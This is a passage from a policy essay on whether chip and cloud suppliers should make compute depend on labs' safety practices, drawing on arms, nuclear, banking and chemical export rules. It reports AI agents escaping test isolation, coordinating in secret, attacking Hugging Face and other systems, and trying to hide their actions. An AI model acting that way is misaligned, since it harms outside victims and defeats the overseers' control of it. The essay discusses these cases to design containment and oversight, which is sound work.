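| Assigns engineers to redesign its network for this run | Probably | *Direct Sales* |
| Tells the lab to split the run between accounts to hide its size | Almost certainly | *Direct Sales* |

Engineering for one customer's run is the most interesting case, because large suppliers do this kind of work for perfectly good reasons. The engineers could say that they wanted the run to work and had no wish for the lab to skip its test. But under this statute the untested run is itself the crime, so anyone working to make it succeed is working to make the crime succeed. The excuse would be much better if the lab's crime were something else, such as lying to investors about the results. And if the engineers didn't know about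 the missing test, they wouldn't be accomplices at all. (The plaintiffs in *Cisco v. Doe* alleged tailored engineering of this sort.)

A financial interest in the customer could count against the provider too. In *Direct Sales*, the justices considered the wholesaler's "stake in the venture" relevant. That stake was the profit it could make only by encouraging Tate's illegal trade. Amazon's stake in Anthropic is different because owning part of a lawful business doesn't show that the owner wants it to break the law. A bonus to the provider that depended on finishing the untested run before inspectors arrived would be much stronger evidence of that.

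### Blame without liability

Kagan said that Mexico had plausibly alleged a "lesser wrong" than aiding and abetting, and that responsible makers might well impose controls on their distributors. The Court therefore didn't clear the makers of all blame.

Criminal law has good reason to require more than morality does before it holds someone responsible. American law punishes someone who aids and abets a federal crime as if they had committed it, and a shopkeeper who sells kitchen knives shouldn't risk prison because one buyer in a million will stab somebody. But the higher legal standard doesn't make it right to keep supplying a shop that sells to cartels, and on Lepora and Goodin's account of complicity, a knowing contribution is enough for blame.

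Suppose a maker sells its guns through 1,000 shops of equal size, and 20 of them account for 80% of the guns that traffickers buy. Cutting off those 20 would cost the maker at most 2% of its sales. Even if traffickers replaced three-quarters of the lost guns at other shops, they would get a fifth fewer guns overall. A maker that could identify the 20 shops cheaply and chose not to would deserve serious blame, even if no court could hold it liable.

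Selling to everyone on equal terms also matters less in ethics than in court. It helped the gun makers in court because it suggested they weren't trying to promote crime. But a cloud provider still knowingly adds to the danger if it serves a lab it knows is reckless, even on the same terms as careful ones.

A supplier's lawyers may nevertheless advise it to stay out of a lab's affairs, because involvement would give it knowledge of what the lab does. The rule on aiding and abetting gives little reason to follow that advice when the involvement is meant to make the lab safer, since engineers who help a lab isolate its agents are not trying to make a crime succeed. Negligence law poses a greater risk, because a company that takes on a safety task and does it badly can sometimes be liable to the people it was meant to protect. That risk is a reason to do the work properly and to be clear with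 the lab about who is responsible for what.

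## Making compute supply depend on a lab's safety practices

A supplier that helps a lab isolate its agents could also require that isolation in the contract, so that the lab loses computing capacity if it lets the isolation lapse. This would be a *supply condition*, a contract term that makes delivery or continued service depend on how the buyer behaves. It differs from a refusal to deal because the lab can still buy, and it knows in advance what would make it lose its machines and how it could get them back. It also differs from a government mandate because the supplier chooses to offer it and the lab agrees to it by signing.

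### What written assurances achieved under NSM-20

The United States has tried something similar with weapons. On 8 February 2024 President Biden, under pressure from Democrats in Congress over the war in Gaza, issued a national security memorandum, NSM-20. Governments receiving certain American-funded weapons had to promise in writing to follow international humanitarian law when using them and not to block American humanitarian aid arbitrarily. Governments at war had 45 days to send their promises, and others had 180. Deliveries would pause if a government missed its deadline. If officials decided that a promise wasn't credible, they had to tell the president and propose a remedy, from seeking fresh assurances to suspending deliveries.

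Seven governments at war, including those of Israel, Ukraine and Nigeria, sent their promises on time. The State Department's *Report to Congress under Section 2 of the National Security Memorandum* (2024) judged all seven promises credible enough for deliveries to continue. It also called it "reasonable to assess" that Israel had used American weapons in ways that broke humanitarian law or fell short of best practice for protecting civilians. The department reasoned that individual violations don't disprove a country's overall commitment if it investigates them. Israel had opened criminal investigations and was reviewing hundreds of incidents, but the department knew of no prosecutions for harm to civilians since the war began.

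Officials had trouble getting evidence. They had no staff in Gaza, and often only the Israeli military knew why it had chosen a target or which weapon it had used. Israel answered some questions but didn't share enough for the officials to establish whether particular American weapons were used in disputed strikes. The offices doing the work received no extra resources.

Critics on both sides attacked the memorandum or its results. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *NSM 20 Letter to President Biden and Secretary Blinken* (2024) complained that there was no objective standard for deciding whether an assurance was "credible and reliable", and described the policy as a concession to anti-Israel sentiment. The Arms Control Association's *Statement on Biden Administration's NSM-20 Finding on Israel* (2024) accused the department of avoiding the question of whether Israel had complied with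 the law. Both complaints seem fair. Without a standard, officials could use the same evidence to justify continuing or stopping arms transfers.

In its summary of the findings, the State Department called the memorandum "a valuable new tool" for getting partner governments to improve their practices, though it was judging its own administration's policy. The clearest achievement was a published admission that Israel had probably misused American weapons, which might otherwise have stayed in internal files. Biden held back one shipment to Israel that spring, but his officials had not found Israel's assurances unreliable. President Trump's national security adviser, Michael Waltz, repealed the policy on 21 February 2025, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Times of Israel's *Trump rips up Biden memo aimed at Israel on rights abuses*.

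The United States judged Israel's promise while wanting to keep arming Israel. It relied on Israel for much of the evidence, and no finding would have automatically stopped a delivery. A compute supplier could avoid all these weaknesses.

### What Huang and Nadella have offered

Jensen Huang told Bloomberg in October 2026 that he would cut off an irresponsible developer after talking to it first. His statement was looser than NSM-20. In the remarks that The Straits Times carried, he mentioned no contract term or written policy, and he didn't say what would count as unsafe, who would decide, or how a developer could win back its supply.

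A lab can't adjust its behaviour to a rule that nobody has written down, and a promise made in an interview may last only as long as the person who made it stays in charge.

Huang was more specific about research. Nvidia is giving $250 million worth of computing time over five years to British institutions that will study safeguards and ways to control AI agents. The results could help every lab contain its systems, but a careless lab would lose nothing by ignoring them.

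A few days earlier, on 10 October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had come closer to describing what such a condition could require. In a post reported in The Straits Times' *Microsoft CEO Nadella calls for ‘emergency brake’ on advanced AI*, he told companies using advanced AI not to rely only on the assurances of the labs that make it. He said they should assume that a model is compromised, keep tamper-proof records of what it does, submit it to independent audits, and ensure an authorised person can stop it mid-task. His advice was for companies that use AI, but Microsoft also supplies computing infrastructure and could require the same precautions from any lab that rents its machines.

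### From knowing the customer to enforcing rules

The idea of giving suppliers this role comes from banking. *Know your customer* rules require banks to establish who their customers are, look harder at risky ones and report suspicious activity. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed similar rules for companies that rent out very large amounts of compute. The checks would apply only to customers using about as much compute as the leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Providers already count chip-hours for billing, so they could tell when a customer was approaching the threshold. They would then ask who owned the company, who ran it and what the computing was for.

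A careless lab could pass these checks because they establish the customer's identity but don't examine its practices. Egan and Heim would also have providers confirm that customers follow safe development practices, but only if the government required them. They cite a more ambitious proposal from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, that the United States reserve its most advanced chips for buyers that agree to minimum standards.

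In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed four jobs for providers: protecting AI systems from theft, keeping records, verifying what customers say, and enforcing rules. They suggested that a provider could write safety requirements into its own terms of service and enforce them without waiting for a law, which would make supply conditional on meeting those requirements. The provider could shut down one piece of work, reduce the customer's capacity or impose a fine instead of cutting the customer off completely.

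They also note that a provider can't tell whether a lab has run a particular safety test without looking at the lab's code or data. If supply depends on safety tests, someone other than the provider therefore has to check them.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a version of Suleyman's idea in which governments would make access to the newest chips conditional on joining a regulatory scheme. Companies would have to notify the government before a frontier training run, describe their security, report large data centres and share the results of safety tests. The incentive to join depends on the newest chips being scarce, as they are now. The scheme is closer to a mandate than to a condition set by a private supplier, since the government would decide who qualified.

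### Writing the condition

Suppose a cloud company rents 100,000 accelerators to a lab and wants the contract to deal with escapes by AI agents. The lab has already signed a safety certificate like the one drafted earlier.

The contract first needs a trigger that records can establish, as the lab's promise to stop a run does. One example is an agent reaching a computer outside its test without permission. The contract should also penalise failing to report an escape within three days, since a lab that expects to lose capacity has a reason to hide one. If reporting an escape leads to a pause costing the lab $5 million, and a hidden escape has a one in four chance of coming to light, the penalty for hiding it must exceed $20 million to make reporting cheaper on average.

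The lab's own logs are the obvious evidence, but agents may tamper with them. According to *Satya Nadella's AI safety plan* (The Indian Express, 2026), later research found that the OpenAI agents involved in the Hugging Face attack had tried to hide what they did. The lab's systems should therefore immediately copy each log entry to a store that neither the agents nor the lab's staff can alter. The cloud company can add its network records and victims can submit their own, whereas the State Department had no comparable records for Gaza.

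Independent engineers, rather than the cloud company, should judge the evidence. The contract could name a panel of three who don't work for either side or a competitor, and the lab and the cloud company could share the cost. If they choose the panel when they sign, neither knows which dispute it will have to settle. The panel would decide whether an escape had happened and, later, whether the lab had fixed the problem. The cloud company could pause the affected work at once on good evidence, but would have to let it resume if the panel didn't confirm the escape within seven days.

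The response should depend on what the panel finds:

| The panel's finding | What the cloud company stops | What the lab must do to resume |
|---|---|---|
| An escape that harmed no outsider | Tests of that kind | Pass a repeat of the test, run by an auditor |
| An escape that damaged an outsider's systems | Also, training of the model involved | Also, notify the victims and agree how to compensate them |
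| A second escape within six months | All agent tests and large training runs | Pass an outside review of all its isolation |
| An escape that the lab hid | All training, with a right to end the contract | Pass the same review and disclose any other incidents |

The lab's finished models and the machines it uses to monitor its agents would normally keep running. Heim and colleagues point out that a provider can easily suspend a whole account but can't single out one model without seeing the customer's code or data. The contract should therefore require the lab to keep agent tests, training and customer service in separate accounts.

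The lab could appeal to a second panel. The pause should continue during the appeal, because resuming by mistake could let the agents out again, while the harm from a mistaken pause is financial. If the lab won, the cloud company would pay for the idle machines and the delay. At $3 an hour per accelerator, leaving 5,000 idle for ten days would cost $3.6 million. That is a small sum for a large cloud company, but it is a reason to check the evidence before stopping anything.

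During a justified pause, the lab should keep paying its rent, because otherwise the cloud company would lose money whenever it enforced the condition. If the company rents the idle machines to someone else, it should credit the lab with the proceeds so that it doesn't profit from the pause either.

The lab also needs a definite way to end the pause. If it had to convince the cloud company that there were "no remaining concerns", it might never regain access to the machines. It would be fairer to require the lab to pass a repeat of the failed test, though passing would show only that it had closed one escape route.

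### The condition and the Hugging Face break-in

Suppose this condition had been in OpenAI's contract with its main cloud provider when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. The provider might have noticed the traffic, but AI developers download models from Hugging Face all the time, so a connection to it would not normally look suspicious. It would have looked very suspicious if the contract had listed the test machines as isolated. Even then, the agents might have gone through another machine that was allowed to be online.

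Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Any supplier could then know that someone had broken in, but not that a customer's agents had done it. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Under the three-day rule, its provider would have known of this by 23 July and could have stopped similar tests that day. The panel would have had until 30 July to confirm the escape.

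Without the rule, a supplier that wanted detailed public findings would have had to wait until 26 August, when OpenAI and METR published their reports. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. A supplier could hardly have learned this from its own network records.

The condition might not have changed much in July. OpenAI moved to contain its agents as soon as it suspected them, and in August it announced a two-week pause in some of its training. The main difference would have been that an outsider decided when the tests were safe to resume. The condition would not have prevented the break-in, because it takes effect only after an escape. To have a chance of preventing the first escape, the contract would also have to require an auditor to try to break out before the lab ran a large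 test. The auditor might still have missed the route the agents used.

The condition would have mattered more in the following months. The Indian Express describes a growing number of incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies in which agents broke out of tests and hacked other systems, including American and Australian government websites. A second escape at OpenAI within six months would have stopped all of its large training runs with that provider. That would be reasonable if the agents had broken into another company, but excessive if one agent had merely loaded a public web page. The third row of the table should therefore count only escapes in which agents got into somebody else's systems.

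### Whether suppliers would enforce it

Chip and cloud companies are not experts in containment, but under this condition they don't have to be, because the panel makes the technical decisions. The panel might struggle to make them quickly, though. METR's report on Hugging Face came out 44 days after the attack ended. A panel could probably establish within seven days that agents had escaped, but working out how, and whether the lab had fixed the problem, could take much longer. A lab might therefore lose several weeks of work after a serious incident.

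Labs that rent computing from competitors, as Anthropic does from Google, have more reason to worry about giving suppliers the power to withhold it over safety practices. A narrow trigger and an independent panel make that power harder to abuse. Google should also have to follow the same rules when it trains its own models. Heim and colleagues argue that a company shouldn't escape oversight by describing its computing as internal use. If Google wouldn't let the panel pause Google's own training, Anthropic would be right to refuse the condition.

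Getting suppliers to enforce the condition is harder when enforcement is bad for business. In *The Semiconductor Industry and Regulatory Compliance*, an August 2025 essay, Schneier, Andrew Kidd and Celine Lee argue that American chip companies have consistently put profits ahead of complying with export controls. Big banks, by contrast, employ thousands of compliance staff because they expect huge fines if they don't comply. TD Bank, for example, paid almost $2 billion over its weak controls on money laundering.

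Egan and Heim recount that regulators didn't enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and that few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. A cloud company would face no such penalty for ignoring a term in its own contract.

If the lab keeps paying rent during a pause, the cloud company has less reason to ignore safety problems, but it may still want the lab's next order. Amazon's stake in Anthropic would also lose value if a long pause set the lab back. The contract could let the panel publish its findings, so that a cloud company that kept supplying a lab after an adverse finding would have to do so openly, though some might still do it.

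A lab that disliked the condition could look for another supplier, but it might wait a long time for one with enough chips, since Huang expects demand for AI infrastructure to exceed the supply of components for years. A careful lab would also have little reason to leave, because moving a large training programme would probably cost more than an occasional pause, while a careless lab would have more to gain from moving or from buying chips for its own data centre. Once a lab had its own chips, the seller could enforce the condition only by withholding later deliveries.

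Existing contracts are another obstacle. Anthropic's Broadcom leases can be cancelled only in a default, and some of its cloud commitments run into the 2030s. A supplier can't add a condition to such a contract unless the lab agrees. But it could insist on one in the next contract, which a lab that keeps expanding will soon need.

### Acting alone, together or under law

A supplier that sets safety conditions on its own faces the fewest legal difficulties. American law generally lets a company choose its customers and terms, although a dominant company such as Nvidia has less freedom. However, the lab can switch to a supplier that doesn't set those conditions.

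If Amazon, Google and Microsoft all agreed to impose the same safety condition, a lab would have far fewer other suppliers to turn to. But competitors that agree to cut off a customer risk an antitrust suit for organising a boycott. Some labs are already defending a suit over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. A sincere concern for safety might not protect the suppliers, since companies that wanted to harm a rival would claim the same motive.

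Egan and Heim want compute providers to share information so that a customer can't avoid checks by splitting a large project among several of them, but they warn that antitrust law may restrict this. They suggest using private set intersection, which lets two companies find the names on both of their customer lists without revealing the rest. They also note that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and they recommend official guidance for compute providers.

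A warning that a lab's agents are attacking other companies' networks looks very much like information about a cyber threat, unlike an agreement to stop serving the lab. Suppliers would probably face less legal risk if they shared the warning and each decided separately what to do about it, though they should get legal advice before relying on that distinction.

A law could bind every supplier and lab, penalise suppliers that didn't enforce it, and protect those that did from antitrust claims. It would also let public officials, who answer to voters, decide how much risk is acceptable. The Trump administration has taken a small step in this direction. On 9 October 2026 its new Super Intelligence Force said companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm. It threatened consequences for delay but didn't specify them.

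But government policy can change quickly. NSM-20 lasted just over a year, whereas a five-year supply contract signed in 2026 would still be in force after the next presidential election. A government could also misuse control over chips, for instance by threatening a lab that had criticised it. A private condition with an independent panel is less open to such misuse, and a supplier can introduce one without waiting for Congress.

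A supplier could start by publishing a safety condition for labs and putting it in its next large contract. A law could later set a minimum for all suppliers, so that labs would gain much less by moving to a less demanding one. Suppliers could still ask for more, such as having an auditor try to break out of the test environment before every large agent test.

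## Where the comparison with arms breaks down

A chip company could object to such a condition by arguing that the rules of the arms trade don't apply to it because it doesn't sell weapons. Jensen Huang made this objection when he told students at Stanford University that comparing Nvidia's GPUs to atomic bombs was "stupid". "There are a billion people with Nvidia GPUs," he said, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*. He added that he recommended them to his own family, but "I don't advocate atomic bombs to anybody". When Patel repeated Amodei's remark about North Korea, Huang called the comparison "lunacy", and said later that "you might as well say it to electricity".

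Some critics who don't sell chips also reject the comparison. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) write of AI, "It's not a weapon at all. It's a general-purpose technology." They accept that AI might help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, but argue that having more physics PhDs might too, and nobody regulates degrees like weapons. They want governments to work through existing bodies, such as those that oversee medicines and aviation, and think nuclear-style proposals take time away from this.

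These critics mostly attack the comparison with nuclear weapons, and Huang is right that a GPU is not a bomb. But a comparison can be useful even where it fails. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and argues that finding out why a policy won't transfer is itself a lesson. This also applies to the comparison with the arms trade. Each difference between weapons and AI chips may weaken a supplier's duty, strengthen it or change what it requires.

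### A product with many uses

Selling accelerators needs less justification than selling bombs because accelerators have so many peaceful uses. The supplier's duty is therefore much weaker in ordinary cases. For example, Nvidia needn't ask a student who buys one graphics card what she will do with it.

Huang's example of electricity shows the limits of the excuse. An electricity company doesn't ask what its customers plug in, but if it learns that one of them has connected his garden fence to the mains, it should cut him off before a child touches the fence. The fact that electricity also runs hospitals wouldn't justify continuing to supply him.

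The many uses of AI compute also change what a careful seller can do. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that a country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade, whereas no "mode" separates peaceful AI from harmful AI. A system that helps scientists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. This difference lets nuclear exporters build limits into their goods. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023), which exporting states have agreed among themselves, suppliers should design enrichment plants, as far as practicable, so that they can't enrich uranium beyond 20%. Nobody knows how to make an accelerator that will train only safe models, so a compute supplier has to look at how the lab using it behaves.

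### A cluster built for one training run

Suppose a lab orders 200,000 accelerators for a training run. The supplier's engineers plan the building with the lab and design a network that lets all the chips work on one model. Egan and Heim note that the way chips are grouped and networked tends to depend on their purpose, and that customers generally specify this when they order. The supplier therefore knows what the cluster is for before installing it.

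Nuclear exporters draw a line that helps here. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023) exempt software that shops sell from stock without restriction, if the buyer can install it without substantial help from the supplier. A graphics card would pass both parts of that test. The cluster fails both. It is closer to the goods under the group's stricter rules, which are "especially designed or prepared for nuclear use", in the words of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *What is the difference between the Part 1 and Part 2 Guidelines?*

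The supplier could reply that a 100-day training run uses only about 5% of a cluster's life if the machines last five years. Afterwards, the lab might use them to serve finished models or look for new medicines. Those later uses are a reason to value the cluster, but the supplier still knows about the training run.

A better reply is that a supplier can know how a cluster will be used without knowing that anyone will be hurt. The AI lab will train a general model, which itself has many uses. The cluster is therefore more like a laboratory for studying dangerous viruses than a bomb. A builder may construct such a laboratory, but would be wrong to fit ordinary doors and ventilation because the client was in a hurry.

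In this case, the many uses of accelerators barely weaken the supplier's duty. The supplier has to ask about containment, as an arms maker has to ask about targets. It can also design for containment, which an arms maker can seldom do. For example, it might put agent tests on a network with no physical link to the internet. The nuclear guidelines similarly tell suppliers to encourage plant designs that are easy to inspect.

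*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects to using compute to govern domestic labs. It calls limiting the domestic economy's compute "senseless" and warns that chips that can check users' computations for misuse would have a government-mandated security hole. Both are good points against a national scheme, but they don't apply to a separate network in one building, which doesn't ration chips or require a back door.

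### Accidents instead of attacks

Soldiers usually fire weapons on purpose, even if they don't mean to hit everyone they hit, but the harm people fear most from a frontier AI lab is an accident. This makes the lab's chip or cloud supplier less blameworthy than an arms supplier, since helping a careless person is not as bad as helping a murderer.

This difference also changes what the supplier should try first. A course on handling rifles safely won't stop an army that means to kill its prisoners, so refusing to sell is often the only useful thing an arms exporter can do. A lab doesn't want its AI agents to escape, so the supplier can start by offering better isolation, which the lab has its own reason to accept unless it costs too much or slows the work.

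Promises, on the other hand, are worth less. An end-use certificate mainly records what the buyer intends, and a lab can sincerely intend to contain its agents and still fail. OpenAI presumably never meant its agents to break into Hugging Face. A compute supplier therefore needs test results more than assurances. (Intentions matter again if the danger is that the lab's own customers will misuse a model, because some of them will mean harm.)

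### Companies instead of governments

AI labs are mostly private companies, whereas an air force is part of a state. Klyman and Piliero report that companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two. Inspectors, courts and police can enforce the law against a company, but no inspector can close an air force's headquarters for breaking it. Suppliers to AI companies therefore shouldn't have to be the final safeguard against their customers' misconduct.

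This weakens the supplier's duty only as far as the state uses its powers. American labs need no licence for a training run, so their suppliers get little relief for now. Klyman and Piliero mention the Outer Space Treaty, which makes countries responsible for what their companies do in space and so gives governments a reason to supervise them. A similar rule for AI might leave suppliers with less to do.

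In some ways, a supplier can insist on safety more easily when its customer is a company rather than a state. An exporter may find it hard to enforce a government's promise, as Switzerland found with its grenades, but a cloud company can sue a lab that breaks its contract. A lab also has no population to defend, so a supplier needs less justification to refuse it than to refuse a threatened state.

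### No record of catastrophe

An arms exporter can look up what an air force did in its last war, but AI has not yet caused mass deaths. Klyman and Piliero make this observation and add that governments created the nuclear rules only after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Horowitz and Kahn likewise trace those rules to a worldwide agreement about the danger, based on what the bombs had done. People who work on AI have no such agreement about its danger.

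The lack of past disasters to study weakens the case for refusing to supply a lab, because the supplier has less evidence that anything terrible will happen, and unlikely disasters are hard to weigh. But it strengthens the duty to investigate, since nobody can look up the answer and the supplier has to study escapes and near misses instead.

A lab's clean safety record should not reassure a chip or cloud supplier much. If a lab had a 5% chance of an escape in every large test, it would have more than a one-in-three chance of getting through 20 tests without an escape. The record also goes out of date. An air force with the same jets and commanders will probably behave next year much as it did last year, but a lab's next model may be able to do things that none of its earlier models could.

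### A seller in the same danger

Saudi air strikes seldom endanger the shareholders of BAE Systems, which supplies Saudi warplanes, but a large enough AI disaster could harm a compute supplier's own staff, customers and investors. This gives the supplier a self-interested reason to be careful, but it does not follow that the supplier needs no rules.

A supplier can profit from a sale that is bad for the world even if it would bear some of the harm itself. Suppose a sale would earn a supplier $50 million and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an accident that costs the world $1 trillion. The sale would cost the world $100 million on average. If $10 billion of the loss fell on the supplier and its shareholders, the sale would cost them only $1 million on average, so they would gladly make it.

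Sharing a danger doesn't make it fair to impose it on other people. A drunk driver risks his own life too, but that gives pedestrians no less reason to complain. If anything, sharing the danger adds to a supplier's duties, because the company should also tell its shareholders what it is exposing them to.

A chip supplier's optimism may be a little more believable than an arms dealer's. Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) notes that Huang can sell more chips the more AI grows and the fewer restrictions it faces. But it also quotes Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, who thinks Huang is "genuinely a techno-optimist". Both are probably true, and Huang could still underestimate a risk when he has so much to gain, even if he is sincere.

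### Few sellers

A government that wants rifles can buy them from factories in many countries, but the supply of AI chips depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips. Two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The contrast is weaker for advanced weapons, since only Lockheed Martin makes the F-35.

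A supplier with few rivals has a stronger duty, because its refusal is more likely to change what happens. According to the same proposal, AI chips typically last only a few years. A lab therefore has to keep buying them, whereas a militia can use a rifle for decades, so the chip supplier has more chances to set conditions.

Researchers disagree about how long this will last. Horowitz and Kahn think the lead of today's chip companies is temporary and that Chinese firms may catch up. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says the view of chips as a permanent chokepoint is outdated, because developers increasingly improve their models through better algorithms. It cites DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a competitive model for far less than its American rivals spent. By contrast, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which proposes that governments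 treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, reports a correlation of over 95% between the compute used for a model and its scores on standard tests.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A better algorithm lets a lab do more with the chips it has, but extra chips would still help, as Patel argued to Huang. If so, a supplier's refusal to sell will slow a frontier lab down without stopping it, and delivering only half an order will also make a difference. Halving an order of nuclear weapons would make much less difference because, as Horowitz and Kahn say, what matters most is whether a country has any.

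Market power brings its own duties. A lab that Nvidia turns away may have no other supplier, so Nvidia owes it an explanation and a chance to respond. A rifle dealer with hundreds of competitors would owe a customer much less.

### Nuclear suppliers' rules

The arms trade is only partly a guide for AI suppliers, so another trade might be a better model. Nuclear exporters are the obvious candidates, because they also sell useful goods that could contribute to a catastrophe.

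India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, after promising Canada and the United States that it would use their nuclear exports only for peaceful purposes. Exporting states responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Since 1992 its members have agreed to sell reactors, fuel and similar goods to a country without nuclear weapons only if the International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect all the country's peaceful nuclear material, including material from other suppliers. If the agency reports a serious breach, the suppliers should consider suspending deliveries while it investigates.

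A second set of rules covers dual-use goods such as machine tools. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why were the NSG Part 2 Guidelines created?* explains that a secret weapons programme had bought unlisted goods and used them to make items on the original list. Exporters now have to ask whether the goods suit the stated use and whether that use suits the buyer, and should refuse if the risk of diversion is "unacceptable". They should also require a licence for goods on neither list if the buyer may intend them for a nuclear explosive.

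The model is attractive because inspection is an ordinary condition of supply. The exporter doesn't have to accuse anyone, and the inspectors don't work for it. A lab under similar terms would let auditors examine all its large training runs, so it couldn't avoid scrutiny by moving the risky ones to another company's machines. The rules also make a sensible exception for emergencies, letting exporters supply a country that lacks full inspections if an existing plant needs the goods to operate safely. Similarly, a cloud company should keep a lab's monitoring going during a pause.

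*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would apply the idea to chips through a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which members would export chips only to countries that met agreed safeguards. An export rule alone would not cover a sale from California to Texas, but the agreement would also require members to bring their domestic policies into line.

Inspectors can weigh uranium, but nobody has an equally good way to measure whether a lab can contain its AI agents. The model's other flaw is favouritism. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group waived its inspection rule for India, which kept its weapons plants closed to inspectors. The Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India* describes three days of American pressure on reluctant members. Because the group decides by consensus, a single member could stop it from cutting India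 off if India later broke its commitments. Compute suppliers would be just as tempted to make an exception for a favourite customer, and no single supplier should be able to veto a suspension.

### Banks' checks on their customers

Under know-your-customer rules, a bank can report a suspicious customer without deciding whether the customer is guilty. This is the rules' great advantage as a model for cloud companies, which could likewise report a warning sign and leave the investigation to officials. Egan and Heim suggest several such signs, including a request for far more compute than today's leading models need and a customer that seems to be training a model after saying it would only run one.

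People soon learn to stay below a reporting threshold. When American banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, customers began splitting them up, and Congress eventually made this a crime. A lab could split a project among several clouds in the same way. The checks are also expensive. By one estimate that Egan and Heim cite, American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion complying with financial crime rules in 2022.

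The more basic problem is that a careless lab can pass identity checks. Schneier and his co-authors also want chip companies to audit their customers' customers, but those audits would mainly help find smugglers.

### Chemical makers' duties

Chemical companies have to consider how their customers use their products. Suppose a firm in the European Union makes a solvent whose vapour damages the liver. If the firm makes ten tonnes or more a year, the EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, requires it to work out how customers can use the solvent safely and send them instructions. A workshop that wants to spray the solvent instead of brushing it on can ask the maker to assess the new use. If the maker finds spraying too dangerous, it must explain why, in writing, to the workshop and to the EU's chemicals agency. The workshop must tell its supplier if it learns that the recommended precautions may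 not be adequate.

This model deals with a useful product, a lawful buyer and an accident that neither side wants, so it fits a frontier lab much better than anything in the arms trade does. It also makes information flow both ways. If one lab's agents escaped through a trusted program, its cloud provider could warn every other lab that used the program, without naming the first lab.

A solvent's maker can test it because it behaves in much the same way in every workshop, but the danger from a computing cluster depends on what the lab trains, which the supplier usually understands less well than the lab does. The solvent maker's duty is also mostly to inform. A workshop that throws the instructions away may still get more solvent unless an inspector intervenes or the maker stops selling to it.

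The chemical rules therefore fit the kind of harm best, but only the nuclear rules make supply depend on inspection. A company that builds a 200,000-chip cluster for one lab needs inspection, because the lab could ignore the company's advice. A firm that rents out fifty chips at a time could probably rely on giving instructions, as a chemical maker does, and checking who is paying, as a bank does.
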